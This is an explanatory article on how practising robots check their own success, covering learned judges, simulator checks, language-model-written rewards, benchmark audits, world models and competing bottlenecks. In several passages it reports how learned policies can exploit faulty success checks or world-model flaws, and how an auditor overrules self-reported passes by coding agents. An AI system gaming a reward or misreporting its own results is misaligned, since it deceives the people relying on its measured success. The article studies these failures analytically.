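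A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, first picks out the possible tasks from the fixed list of eight. FIND then favours the ones the robot does badly. If *p*ᵢ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task *i*, the task gets the weight

*w*ᵢ = max(ε, 1 − *p*ᵢ),

where the small number ε keeps mastered tasks from disappearing altogether. Suppose the robot can currently open the drawer (90% success), take out the cube (50%) or hang the mug (30%). The weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, so FIND chooses the mug 54% of the time and the drawer only 8%.

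After the attempt, the same model compares pictures from before and after and judges whether the attempt succeeded. This judgment is used as the reward and to update *p*ᵢ. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 pairs of pictures correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 96%. General models do much worse on wider collections of robot videos, but most of FIND's tasks end with an object plainly in a different place, which is easier to judge.

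Average success, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. The model's grading gave a final figure of 70.4%, so there is no sign that the policy had learned to exploit flaws in that grading. Versions without the preference for weak tasks improved much less.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to step in to fix the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. Most of these interventions came after an object landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. At the same pace, the robot would make about 608 attempts in an eight-hour night. To have an even chance of finishing the night without help, it could need an intervention in only about one attempt in 880, assuming interventions are independent, compared with one in 15 in this run.

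Reversible pairs also exclude a good deal of housework. A robot can unfold a shirt and start again, but it can't uncrack an egg.

### Grading movements instead of attempts

Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, described in *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), works out what the robot should have done when it failed. People still choose the tasks and judge every attempt.

The system uses three networks that were first trained on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. One is the policy, one predicts how a movement will change the scene, and one estimates how close the scene is to success. For each moment in a failed attempt, the system finds a similar moment in a successful one. It generates several movements that suit both moments, predicts their results and keeps the movement whose result is estimated to be closest to success. The policy then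 trains on that movement instead of the one that failed.

Chen and colleagues tested the corrections by returning a robot to 30 failed states and trying three of the candidates from each. The highest-ranked movement led to a recovery 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest once, so the system's internal grades helped predict which corrections would work. They were less reliable for detecting when recovery was impossible. In 8 of 37 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task, but 18% of the frames after those errors still produced corrections for training.

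Average success over seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% after two rounds of 20 attempts per task. On five of those tasks, practice without the corrections reached about 63%, and the full method reached 85%. When a vision-language model chose among the same candidate movements, in the style of SOAR, success was 64%, hardly better than without corrections.

The project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the gain as achieved "without human intervention". That is true of the corrections, but people reset the scene and labelled the outcome of all 40 practice attempts at each task. The human work in the main systems compares as follows:

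| System | Choice of tasks | Judge during practice | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT | Language model | No grades used for practice | Supervision, some steering and resets |
| Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models | Sampled instructions | Predicted steps to the goal | Demonstrations, watching several robots |
| FIND | Model, from a list of eight | Vision-language model | The list, 50 demonstrations per task, rescues |
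| Dynamics-Guided Action Correction | Researchers | People | 25 demonstrations per task, every verdict and reset |

### Does self-set practice drift towards easy checks?

A robot that keeps only the tasks it can grade will practise tasks that are easy to check. Models in FailBench struggled to judge contact, so such a robot would probably spend much of its practice moving objects and little of it assembling them.

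A faulty judge can also distort the choice of task less visibly. Suppose a robot using FIND's rule succeeds at a task 20% of the time, but the judge also passes 80% of the failures. The measured success rate is then 84%, and the task's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.16, so the robot is rewarded for failures and also practises the task less. If the judge never recognises success, the task keeps the highest possible weight, and the robot goes on practising it without ever earning a reward.

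Self-directed practice clearly drifts towards what is easy, but mostly for other reasons. Skew-Fit's predecessors set goals near the starting position because that was where the robot had been. The scripted picking routine produced 95% of AutoRT's episodes because few people were available and the learned policy usually failed. Before their main experiment, Chen and colleagues had a robot carry out about 400 tasks proposed by a language model. These tasks mainly involved simple contact with objects, which the researchers attributed to the programs that positioned the gripper.

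FIND is a better candidate, since all eight of its tasks leave a result that a camera can see. But Fang and colleagues also needed tasks that undo each other and that the policy could already attempt, and both requirements favour tasks with cubes and drawers. Chen and colleagues had people judge every attempt, so they could have chosen chores that a camera cannot grade, but they chose putting socks in a drawer, taking a drink from a microwave and dropping a ball in a basket. A better judge would probably not have changed their choice of tasks much.

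## Can simulation supply the missing check?

A robot that practises in a physics simulator doesn't need a camera to grade its work. To calculate what happens next, the simulator has to keep track of every object's position, angle and speed, and a success detector can simply read those numbers. For the simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, the test came down to one line:

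success = (drawer opening ≥ 54 mm).

Researchers write similar conditions for much finer work. In a nut-and-bolt task from *ForceBench* (2026), the nut must end within 2.5 millimetres of its target horizontally, and its axis must be within 10 degrees of vertical. The nut's base may sit at most 2 millimetres too low or 1 millimetre too high. The gripper must also have opened and moved clear. A camera would rarely be enough to check all these conditions.

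A simulator can also reset a scene instantly and run thousands of copies in parallel, so it meets all three of Karpathy's requirements for practice. But the skill may not work on real objects, and the line of code that checks success may not describe the task.

### Walking and hammering

Walking avoids both problems. In 2025 the robotics company Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid make millions of attempts to walk, with a programmed reward for each. This gave it years of simulated experience in a few hours. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the real robot could then walk "with no tweaks or changes". Practically every humanoid maker now trains walking this way, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more*.

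Stanford CS224R (2026), a university course, describes a common method. Engineers first use the simulator to reward a "teacher" policy and to give it facts a real robot could not measure, such as the friction of the ground. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only its recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings. The real robot runs the student, so it needs neither the reward nor the hidden facts.

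Lee passes on an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, that "the floor doesn't do anything". It stays put, so it is easy to simulate. A hammer moves in the hand, and if the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails in reality.

In a 2017 experiment, a simulation could check exactly whether a simulated hand had hammered in a nail, but the hand could not learn the task from a reward for that result alone. With added rewards for steps along the way, it learned in 50 hours, and 25 human demonstrations cut this to about six. The hand that learned without demonstrations held the hammer in an awkward grip that, according to Understanding AI, probably wouldn't work in real life.

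### Language models that write the reward

Someone still has to turn all those exact positions into a dense reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4, in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the state, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each function that runs.
3. A score supplied by the benchmark, such as the share of successful attempts, ranks the policies.
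4. GPT-4 receives the best function, with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Five separate runs of five rounds each produce 400 reward functions for one task. Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, the generated rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen by training on progressively harder tasks.

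One of the published examples, for turning an object in the hand, has the form

reward = 0.5*R* + 0.3*D* − 0.2*W*.

*R* rises as the object nears its target angle, and *D* rises as the nearest fingertip approaches the object. *W* is a penalty that applies when the object spins at a speed ω above 0.5, and GPT-4 wrote it as exp(−5(ω − 0.5)). The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to less than 0.01 at 1.5. GPT-4 labelled it "angular velocity penalty", so it should presumably grow with speed instead. The loop can still work with such a term because it ranks whole policies by their scores.

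Those scores came from the benchmark's own success conditions. Eureka therefore automates the dense reward and leaves the specification to people.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards from a compact description of the objects in a scene and the functions it could call. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with these rewards did about as well as, or better than, policies trained with experts' rewards. People watched the results and could ask for changes. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a reward that didn't specify which way up the robot should lie, so a person had to add this.

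*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to real robots. Its prompt adds a requirement for safe, smooth movement, because a policy can otherwise score well in simulation by overworking the motors. The system then varies friction and other physical quantities one at a time to find the range in which a first policy still works. The final training varies some of these quantities within those ranges (domain randomisation), and the language model chooses which ones. Compared with robots trained using human-designed set-ups, a four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster on real ground, and a robot hand completed nearly four times as many rotations of a cube. But Ma and colleagues could not tell in simulation which of their final policies was best, because each had trained under different physics, so they tested them all on the real robots.

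The rewards in all three systems depend on quantities such as the positions of the object and the fingertips. To run two cube tasks on a real arm, Xie and colleagues had to estimate the cubes' positions using a depth camera and a model that outlines objects in images. This works for a cube, but a crumpled shirt has no single position to estimate, so the reward code would lack the input it needs.

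### Generated tasks and faulty conditions

A language model that can write rewards can also write tasks. RoboGen (2023) proposed a skill, built a scene for it and wrote the reward or plan for learning it. GenSim (2023) wrote the code for new tabletop tasks, including their goals. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a recent successor in which coding agents build the simulation and revise the reward whenever the arm fails at a task, such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei worries that the policy then learns to suit the simulator's assumptions.

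A written condition can also be wrong about the task, even when people wrote it. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 142 tasks from three widely used simulated benchmarks. A language model read each task's instruction and the code for its success check, then looked for a situation in which the two would disagree. It built that situation in the simulator and ran the original check on it. A second model, which never received the code, compared the result with pictures of the scene. The audit found 61 defects in 49 of the tasks.

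| Fault in the check | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a condition | 17 | "Shake the bottle" passes once the bottle is 3 cm off the table |
| Reads an indirect signal | 16 | A computer mouse counts as placed while the gripper holds it 21 cm above the stand |
| Adds a condition | 15 | A digit 8 fails because it is upside down |
| Accepts too large a region | 10 | A straw lying across the rim counts as inside the cup |
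| Decides too early | 3 | Three stacked blocks pass just before they topple |

Of the 61 defects, 40 let failures pass and 21 rejected successes. Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same episodes. Across all 50 tasks in one benchmark, the verdict changed in 3% to 6% of episodes, depending on the policy, and the policies' ranking stayed the same. Results on some individual tasks changed far more. In one task, the robot had to press a bell, but the check registered contact even when there was still a gap of up to 2 centimetres. After the repair, one policy's success rate on this task fell from 95% to 20%, and another's fell to zero.

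This much error is tolerable for ranking policies. It could do much more harm in training, since reinforcement learning against the original check would reward a robot for stopping just above the bell. Many laboratories use these benchmarks, and for at least one, the developers had confirmed that the checks accept a scripted demonstration. A check that a language model writes for a new task gets less scrutiny and probably has at least as many faults. However, the audit took only 18 minutes and cost only 78 cents per task, so auditing a thousand generated tasks would cost about $780.

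Mistakes also occur in the instructions. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks. One task told the robot to turn on a stove but counted success only if the stove was off. In another, the robot knocked a bottle off the table instead of picking it up, the bottle rolled into the area that counted as the bin, and the check recorded a success.

*RoboAuto* (2026) adds a separate auditor for coding agents that write robot programs. The agent's program marks each stage of its own attempt as a pass or a failure, and the auditor compares these marks with the video and can overrule them. So judging success from video has become useful again, even in a simulator, where the program could look up the state.

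### When the physics is wrong

An accurate check can still give a misleading reward if the simulated world behaves oddly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. The check correctly reported that the can was not in the basket.

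PhysX, the physics engine, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. In similar episodes the false overlap was typically 21.5 millimetres. The engine removes an overlap within one step, which requires a speed of about

21.5 mm / 4 ms ≈ 5.4 m/s.

On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures involved an event like this. After the researchers corrected a threshold in the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A robot trained in the faulty version would have lost reward for placing objects correctly. An error of 2 centimetres would also be far too large for fine work such as ENPIRE's pin insertion.

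Other errors are simply wrong numbers. Chen and colleagues found a simulated hammer with a mass of 1 gram, when a real one weighs about 600 grams. Correcting the mass cut one policy's success at the hammer task from 79% to 27%. On a task with a fan, extra training at the correct mass raised success from 38% to 53%.

Friction is harder to correct because it varies. Suppose two fingers squeeze a hammer of mass *m* from either side with force *N*, and the friction coefficient is μ. The hammer stays put if

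2μ*N* ≥ *mg*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 600-gram hammer then needs a squeeze of 5.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, and 9.8 newtons if μ is 0.3. A policy that learned to squeeze with 7 newtons in a simulator with the higher friction would drop a more slippery hammer. Domain randomisation can help by varying μ during training, so that the policy learns a grip that works across the range. This is fine for a hammer, but with an egg the firmer grip may be too much.

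The Allen Institute for AI recently tested how much varied simulation can achieve. Its researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 different environments. A policy trained on this data could carry out several tasks with rigid objects on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt harder tasks. They list tight insertion and handling cloth, rope, food and fluids as open problems, because simulators don't model these well enough for transfer to real robots, as they do rigid and hinged objects.

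Transfer from simulation can fail even with a rigid block. Two of three coding agents solved ENPIRE's Push-T task in simulation but not in the real world. Cloth is harder to simulate because every fold changes which surfaces touch, so there is no short list of parameters to vary. Laundry is therefore beyond what simulation can currently handle, and there are few reliable figures for how well cloth skills transfer from simulation to real robots.

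### Practising inside predicted video

Another way to avoid writing the physics by hand is to learn it. A world model is a neural network trained on video of robots to predict the next images from the current one and the robot's movements. It can simulate cloth or water if the training videos include them. But its output is only video, so a program can no longer look up the drawer's position as a number, and something has to judge the images. In *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark for these models, the judge has to decide from an image whether a drawer is open, and it gives no credit for an object inside if that is unclear.

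In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran policies inside a world model and had a vision-language model score the videos. The scores preserved the ranking of the policies. The world model predicted arm movements accurately but had trouble with the objects the arm touched, which usually determine whether the robot succeeded.

The best agreement with real trials so far is in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. The paper used six policies from RoboArena, with 90 matched sessions for each. A world model generated a video from the first picture and the policy's sequence of movements, and GPT-5 judged the video. With only six policies, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to almost 1.

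The world model also received each sequence of movements all at once, so the policies never had to react to its mistakes. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), each policy instead chose its next movement from the predicted pictures. This is closer to what practice would require, because an early error in the video can send the policy somewhere it would not have gone in reality.

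A high correlation can also hide a constant bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted videos with results from an ordinary simulator, using four policies on three two-armed tasks. An existing world model often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Its results followed the line

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087.

If the true success rate is 5%, this gives a predicted rate of 13.3%, so at most 38% of the predicted successes would be real. People judged these videos, so a better reward model would not have removed the error. DreamTrue's own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to help separate good policies from bad ones, but too large to distinguish a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time.

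Using a world model to train a policy is riskier than using it to rank policies. VLAW trains a policy this way, with a vision-language model choosing which imagined attempts the policy learns from. If the world model shows some grasps succeeding that would really fail, and the vision-language model accepts some attempts shown as failures, practice can reinforce both kinds of error. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits a flaw in it. Reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that exploit such flaws.

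### Vedder's case for simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects the older kind of simulator to win. He argues that robots will follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text, then carefully chosen examples. The models remained unreliable until developers let them attempt problems and rewarded correct outcomes, and most of the computing now goes into that stage. Robot policies are still at the imitation stage and have similar trouble with reliability. People can correct a robot's mistakes one by one, but Vedder thinks doing so for every new task is untenable.

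The proposed solution is to copy real scenes into a physics simulator, practise there with reinforcement learning, and return the policy to the real robot. RialTo, an early version presented in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (Torne, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024), builds a virtual copy of one particular place, such as someone's kitchen, and uses practice there to make an imitation policy more robust. The Robot Report's *MIT CSAIL teaches robots to do chores using Real-to-Sim-to-Real* (2024) reports a 67% improvement over imitation alone. Companies are now investing in the idea. In July 2026 the AI company World Labs took over SceniX, which turns real tasks into many simulated variations (World Labs, *Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026).

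Vedder's plan has a clear advantage for checking success, because a physics simulator tracks the object positions that a world model lacks. The analogy with language models is weaker. As Lee points out, a proof that passes Lean in training is just as valid outside it, and a program runs by the same rules in both places. Lee adds that most economically valuable robot work resembles hammering more than walking, and that nobody can yet simulate some things well enough, such as a rope or a half-full glass of wine.

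Building the scenes also takes work. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) argues that matching the physics of a Rubik's cube in simulation can take weeks, while anyone can buy a real one. Coding agents have since weakened this argument, at least for rigid objects, because they can build a scene and write its check much faster.

No one knows how accurate the copy must be, according to *Reticulating Splines*, a post from a graduate course on control. The post cites work on self-driving cars in which a crude model did as well as a more accurate one. This is some support for Vedder, since a copy good enough for training may not need perfect physics. But modeling steering is very different from modeling a sleeve sliding over a collar, so the driving result is little evidence about folding shirts. Even with a perfect copy, someone would still have to decide how neat a folded shirt has to be.

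## Is checking success the main limit, or is it data, hardware or exploration?

Even with a perfect check of success, a robot could fail to learn to fold a shirt because it has too little training data, lacks the sense of touch needed to separate two layers of cotton, or never produces a good fold for the check to reward. Roboticists disagree about which of these problems matters most.

### Checking as the bottleneck

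Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, call reward modelling a key bottleneck for reinforcement learning on real robots. On this view, the algorithms already work, but engineers can't apply them to any chore they like because each chore needs its own way to judge success. RL-100's perfect test results, with a person judging success, support this view.

Xiao and colleagues, who built ENPIRE, conjecture that verification is only part of the missing piece, which is a repeatable loop of resetting the scene, making an attempt, verifying the result and refining the policy.

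Both claims concern robots that learn from practice, and would matter less if robots could become reliable by copying people. Vedder thinks imitation alone won't make robots reliable, but several companies are betting heavily on more and better demonstrations.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots mainly lack data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of recordings, which pair video with the robot's movements. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take 100,000 years.

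Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video can supply the missing training data. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and simulators are not accurate at that scale. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but computers cannot yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning is unreliable, and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages.

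The 100,000-year wait assumes that data collection never speeds up. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* suggests shortening it with larger fleets and simulation. For example, 10,000 robots recording day and night would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. A deeper problem is that the estimate is based on how much data language models have used, and nobody knows how much a robot needs.

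### Recording people instead of robots

Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* why steering robots by remote control is a poor way to collect so much data. Every recording needs a robot and a person, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. Companies have therefore begun to record people doing ordinary work with their own hands.

These collections are already much larger than the robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA has a million hours of such recordings, or about 114 years, and released a tenth of them in November 2026. The recordings combine first-person video with tracking of the head and hands. The company Lightwheel had recently released 100,000 hours of first-person video. Paxton (2026) argues in *Ep#102* that this kind of data is cheap,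 covers a wide range of tasks and reflects real physics. But it shows human hands rather than robot hands, and O'Shei points out that video lacks the joint torques and touch signals a robot would need.

In April 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced *GEN-1*, a model first trained on more than 500,000 hours of data from devices worn by people. This pretraining used no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. The table compares GEN-1 with GEN-0, the company's model from November 2025, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

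| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are the best evidence here that data is the limit. Pretraining raised average success from 19% to 64%, and this gain did not depend on a better success detector. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist added reinforcement learning and human guidance as well as data and computing power. The 99% therefore did not come from demonstrations alone, and Generalist does not explain how it scored the robot's practice. The company also says some tasks did not reach 99%.

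*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (Generalist, August 2026) describes a model that lets a person specify a task with one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Without further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks. Ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised this to 83%.

Neither method needs a success detector for the new task. But Generalist calls the success rates modest, and a robot that fails four times in ten still has to become reliable. If it improves through practice, it will need some way to tell whether each attempt succeeded.

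Developers have also begun to train general-purpose models on this kind of data. Vedder reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on first-person human recordings and recordings of people steering robots, and that the model can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

### Robots without a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks most of this data is the wrong kind. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that robots cannot learn human-like dexterity from pictures alone.

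Brooks points out that engineers first prepared the data for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, though people often say the networks learned everything from raw data. In speech recognition, for example, software may cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate each slice into frequency bands. This builds on decades of telephone work that established which parts of a voice a listener needs. Touch has no comparable history, because people have never developed a way to record, store and play back what a hand feels.

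Recording touch would involve a lot of data. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In the first, she needs seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

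She does eventually light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. This suggests that poor touch can make a task slow and clumsy without making it impossible. But she is only one person, and she had spent a lifetime learning to use her hands with full feeling.

Folding T-shirts may depend less on touch than many other chores. Brooks quotes his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says the task needs little force at the wrist, a hand that can open and close, and precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. One of Holson's harder challenges is to take a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and hang it up with at least one button fastened. So a robot could become excellent at folding T-shirts and still be unable to do up a button.

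The closest thing to a rebuttal of Brooks is Generalist's GEN-1.5, which can handle zips, open jars and take money out of wallets, though not reliably. It doesn't show that video is enough, because the model also receives data from other sensors. Generalist also agrees with Brooks in part, blaming the lack of force feedback for some of the slowness of movements recorded by remote control.

Better touch sensors would also help with checking, because success in assembly often depends on contact that video models struggle to judge.

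### When the robot never succeeds

A perfect check is no help if every attempt fails, because every attempt then gets the same reward. This is easy to see in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Attempt *i* gets the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When all the rewards are equal, the algorithm sets the advantages to zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is

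(1 − *p*)ᴳ.

In a group of eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time when the policy's success rate is 1%, and 17% of the time when it is 20%. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies such groups as the reason a weak VLA makes little progress in practice.

The same problem occurs in language models on tasks where success is easy to check. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods failed on a puzzle that the starting model never solved, even though two of them ran for about five times as long as the others. All four worked when the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time.

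Occasional success may not be enough either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that practised fixing software bugs, using tests to check its attempts. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and after 146 training steps it had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Having only about 280 problems also contributed, as did a final reward that could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

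*Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a VLA on demonstrations of a pick-and-place task before letting it practise in simulation. Without this first stage, the VLA's success rate in simulation was still near zero after several million steps, and it never succeeded on the real robot.

Guidance from another model can help a robot reach its first successes. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a trained vision-language-action (VLA) model guided another policy early in practice. This improved results on every task with sparse rewards, including one the VLA had not trained on. The policy often kept improving after the guidance stopped.

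*Learning from Hindsight* applies the relabelling idea of Hindsight Experience Replay to instructions. If a robot puts tape in a bowl instead of a green container, the attempt counts as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". This addresses the exploration problem, but it still requires a check, because a person or system has to recognise correctly that the tape went into the bowl.

Real robots can also take a long time to succeed by chance. *Teaching robots*, from the Australian science agency CSIRO, quotes one of the agency's researchers: "One minute of data takes one minute of real time." A policy that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. AutoEval managed 850 attempts a day with a drawer, and at that rate a policy with a 0.1% success rate would average less than one success a day. A thousand simulated copies making one attempt each would average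 one success in total. Continuous practice also strains the machines, as when AutoEval's motors overheated.

### Experiments that change one thing

The best way to compare these limits is to change one and keep the others fixed. Lee and colleagues came close to this when they trained the same robot arm with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, but with different sources of reward. The failures that remained when a human judged success are those that accurate judgments did not fix. Any additional failures when a model judged success are an estimate of how many the less accurate judgments caused.

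| Judge and task | Failure rate | Failure rate with human judge | Difference, in points | 95% interval for difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, toy monkey | 50% | 25% | 25 | −5 to 49 |
| RoboReward, drawer | 20% | 10% | 10 | −13 to 33 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, toy monkey | 90% | 25% | 65 | 35 to 81 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, drawer | 55% | 10% | 45 | 16 to 66 |

The intervals are wide because each policy had only 20 test attempts, and they don't account for variation between training runs. Still, the results with Gemini are good evidence that a poor judge can waste most of a robot's practice. The results with RoboReward are consistent with it wasting much of the practice or none. Newer general models judge such simple tasks much better, so they would probably waste less practice than Gemini did.

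Hardware and a lack of demonstrations do not explain all the failures that remained when a human judged success. Practice stopped after 6,000 steps, and more of it might have removed some. More detailed feedback might also have helped, because the human judged only the end of each attempt. Other projects that used human verdicts had results ranging from no failures in RL-100's tests to a 35% failure rate on RL Token's screw task. Even a perfect check would therefore leave few failures on some tasks and many on others.

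In ENPIRE's Push-T experiment, all three coding agents succeeded in simulation, but only one succeeded at the same task on a real robot. Success is easy to check in both settings, so the difference must come largely from something else, such as friction and contact.

This is suggestive, but there were only six runs. If simulation or reality made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded by chance, all three simulated runs would be among those four one time in five. The real robot also had to locate the block with a camera and could make fewer attempts in the same time, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of physics.

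Comparing the sizes of these effects would not show which limit matters most. Replacing a human judge with RoboReward is a fairly small change, while removing all of GEN-0's pretraining is an enormous one. The experiments also used different robots and tasks. Lee and colleagues chose tasks whose outcomes are easy to see, which probably makes checking look less important than it would for tasks involving a plug or a screw. To compare the limits fairly, researchers would have to vary the judge, the amount of data and the sensors on the same tasks.

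### How one limit affects another

Even then, the answer would depend on how well the robot performed at the start. Suppose each attempt takes 88 seconds, as in AutoEval's drawer task, and a check passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The table compares this check with a perfect one.

| Starting success rate | Check | Real successes passed per hour | Failures passed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
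| 5% | 90% accurate | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 5% | Perfect | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 90% accurate | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | Perfect | 20.5 | 0 |

A perfect check removes the false positives but hardly increases the number of successes the robot can learn from. A better starting policy produces ten times as many successes, and it also means that a much larger share of the attempts an imperfect check passes are real successes. More demonstrations can therefore reduce both the exploration problem and the checking problem by improving the starting policy.

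The advantage may shrink as the policy improves. A robot that has stopped dropping shirts can still leave a crease inside a fold, and a camera is much more likely to miss a crease than a dropped shirt. If most of the remaining failures are like this, the check will become less accurate even though nobody has changed it.

Better checks can also reduce the shortage of data. Potter notes that training needs either examples of a task done correctly or a way to score attempts. A demonstration is usually a correct example because the person kept going until the job was done, but a robot's own recordings contain both successes and failures. Goldberg's plan to learn from working robots depends on telling the successes from the failures. A failure is fairly easy to detect when a sorting machine drops a package. A fleet of household robots could record thousands of hours of folding every day, but without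 a reliable check its engineers wouldn't know which folds to train on.
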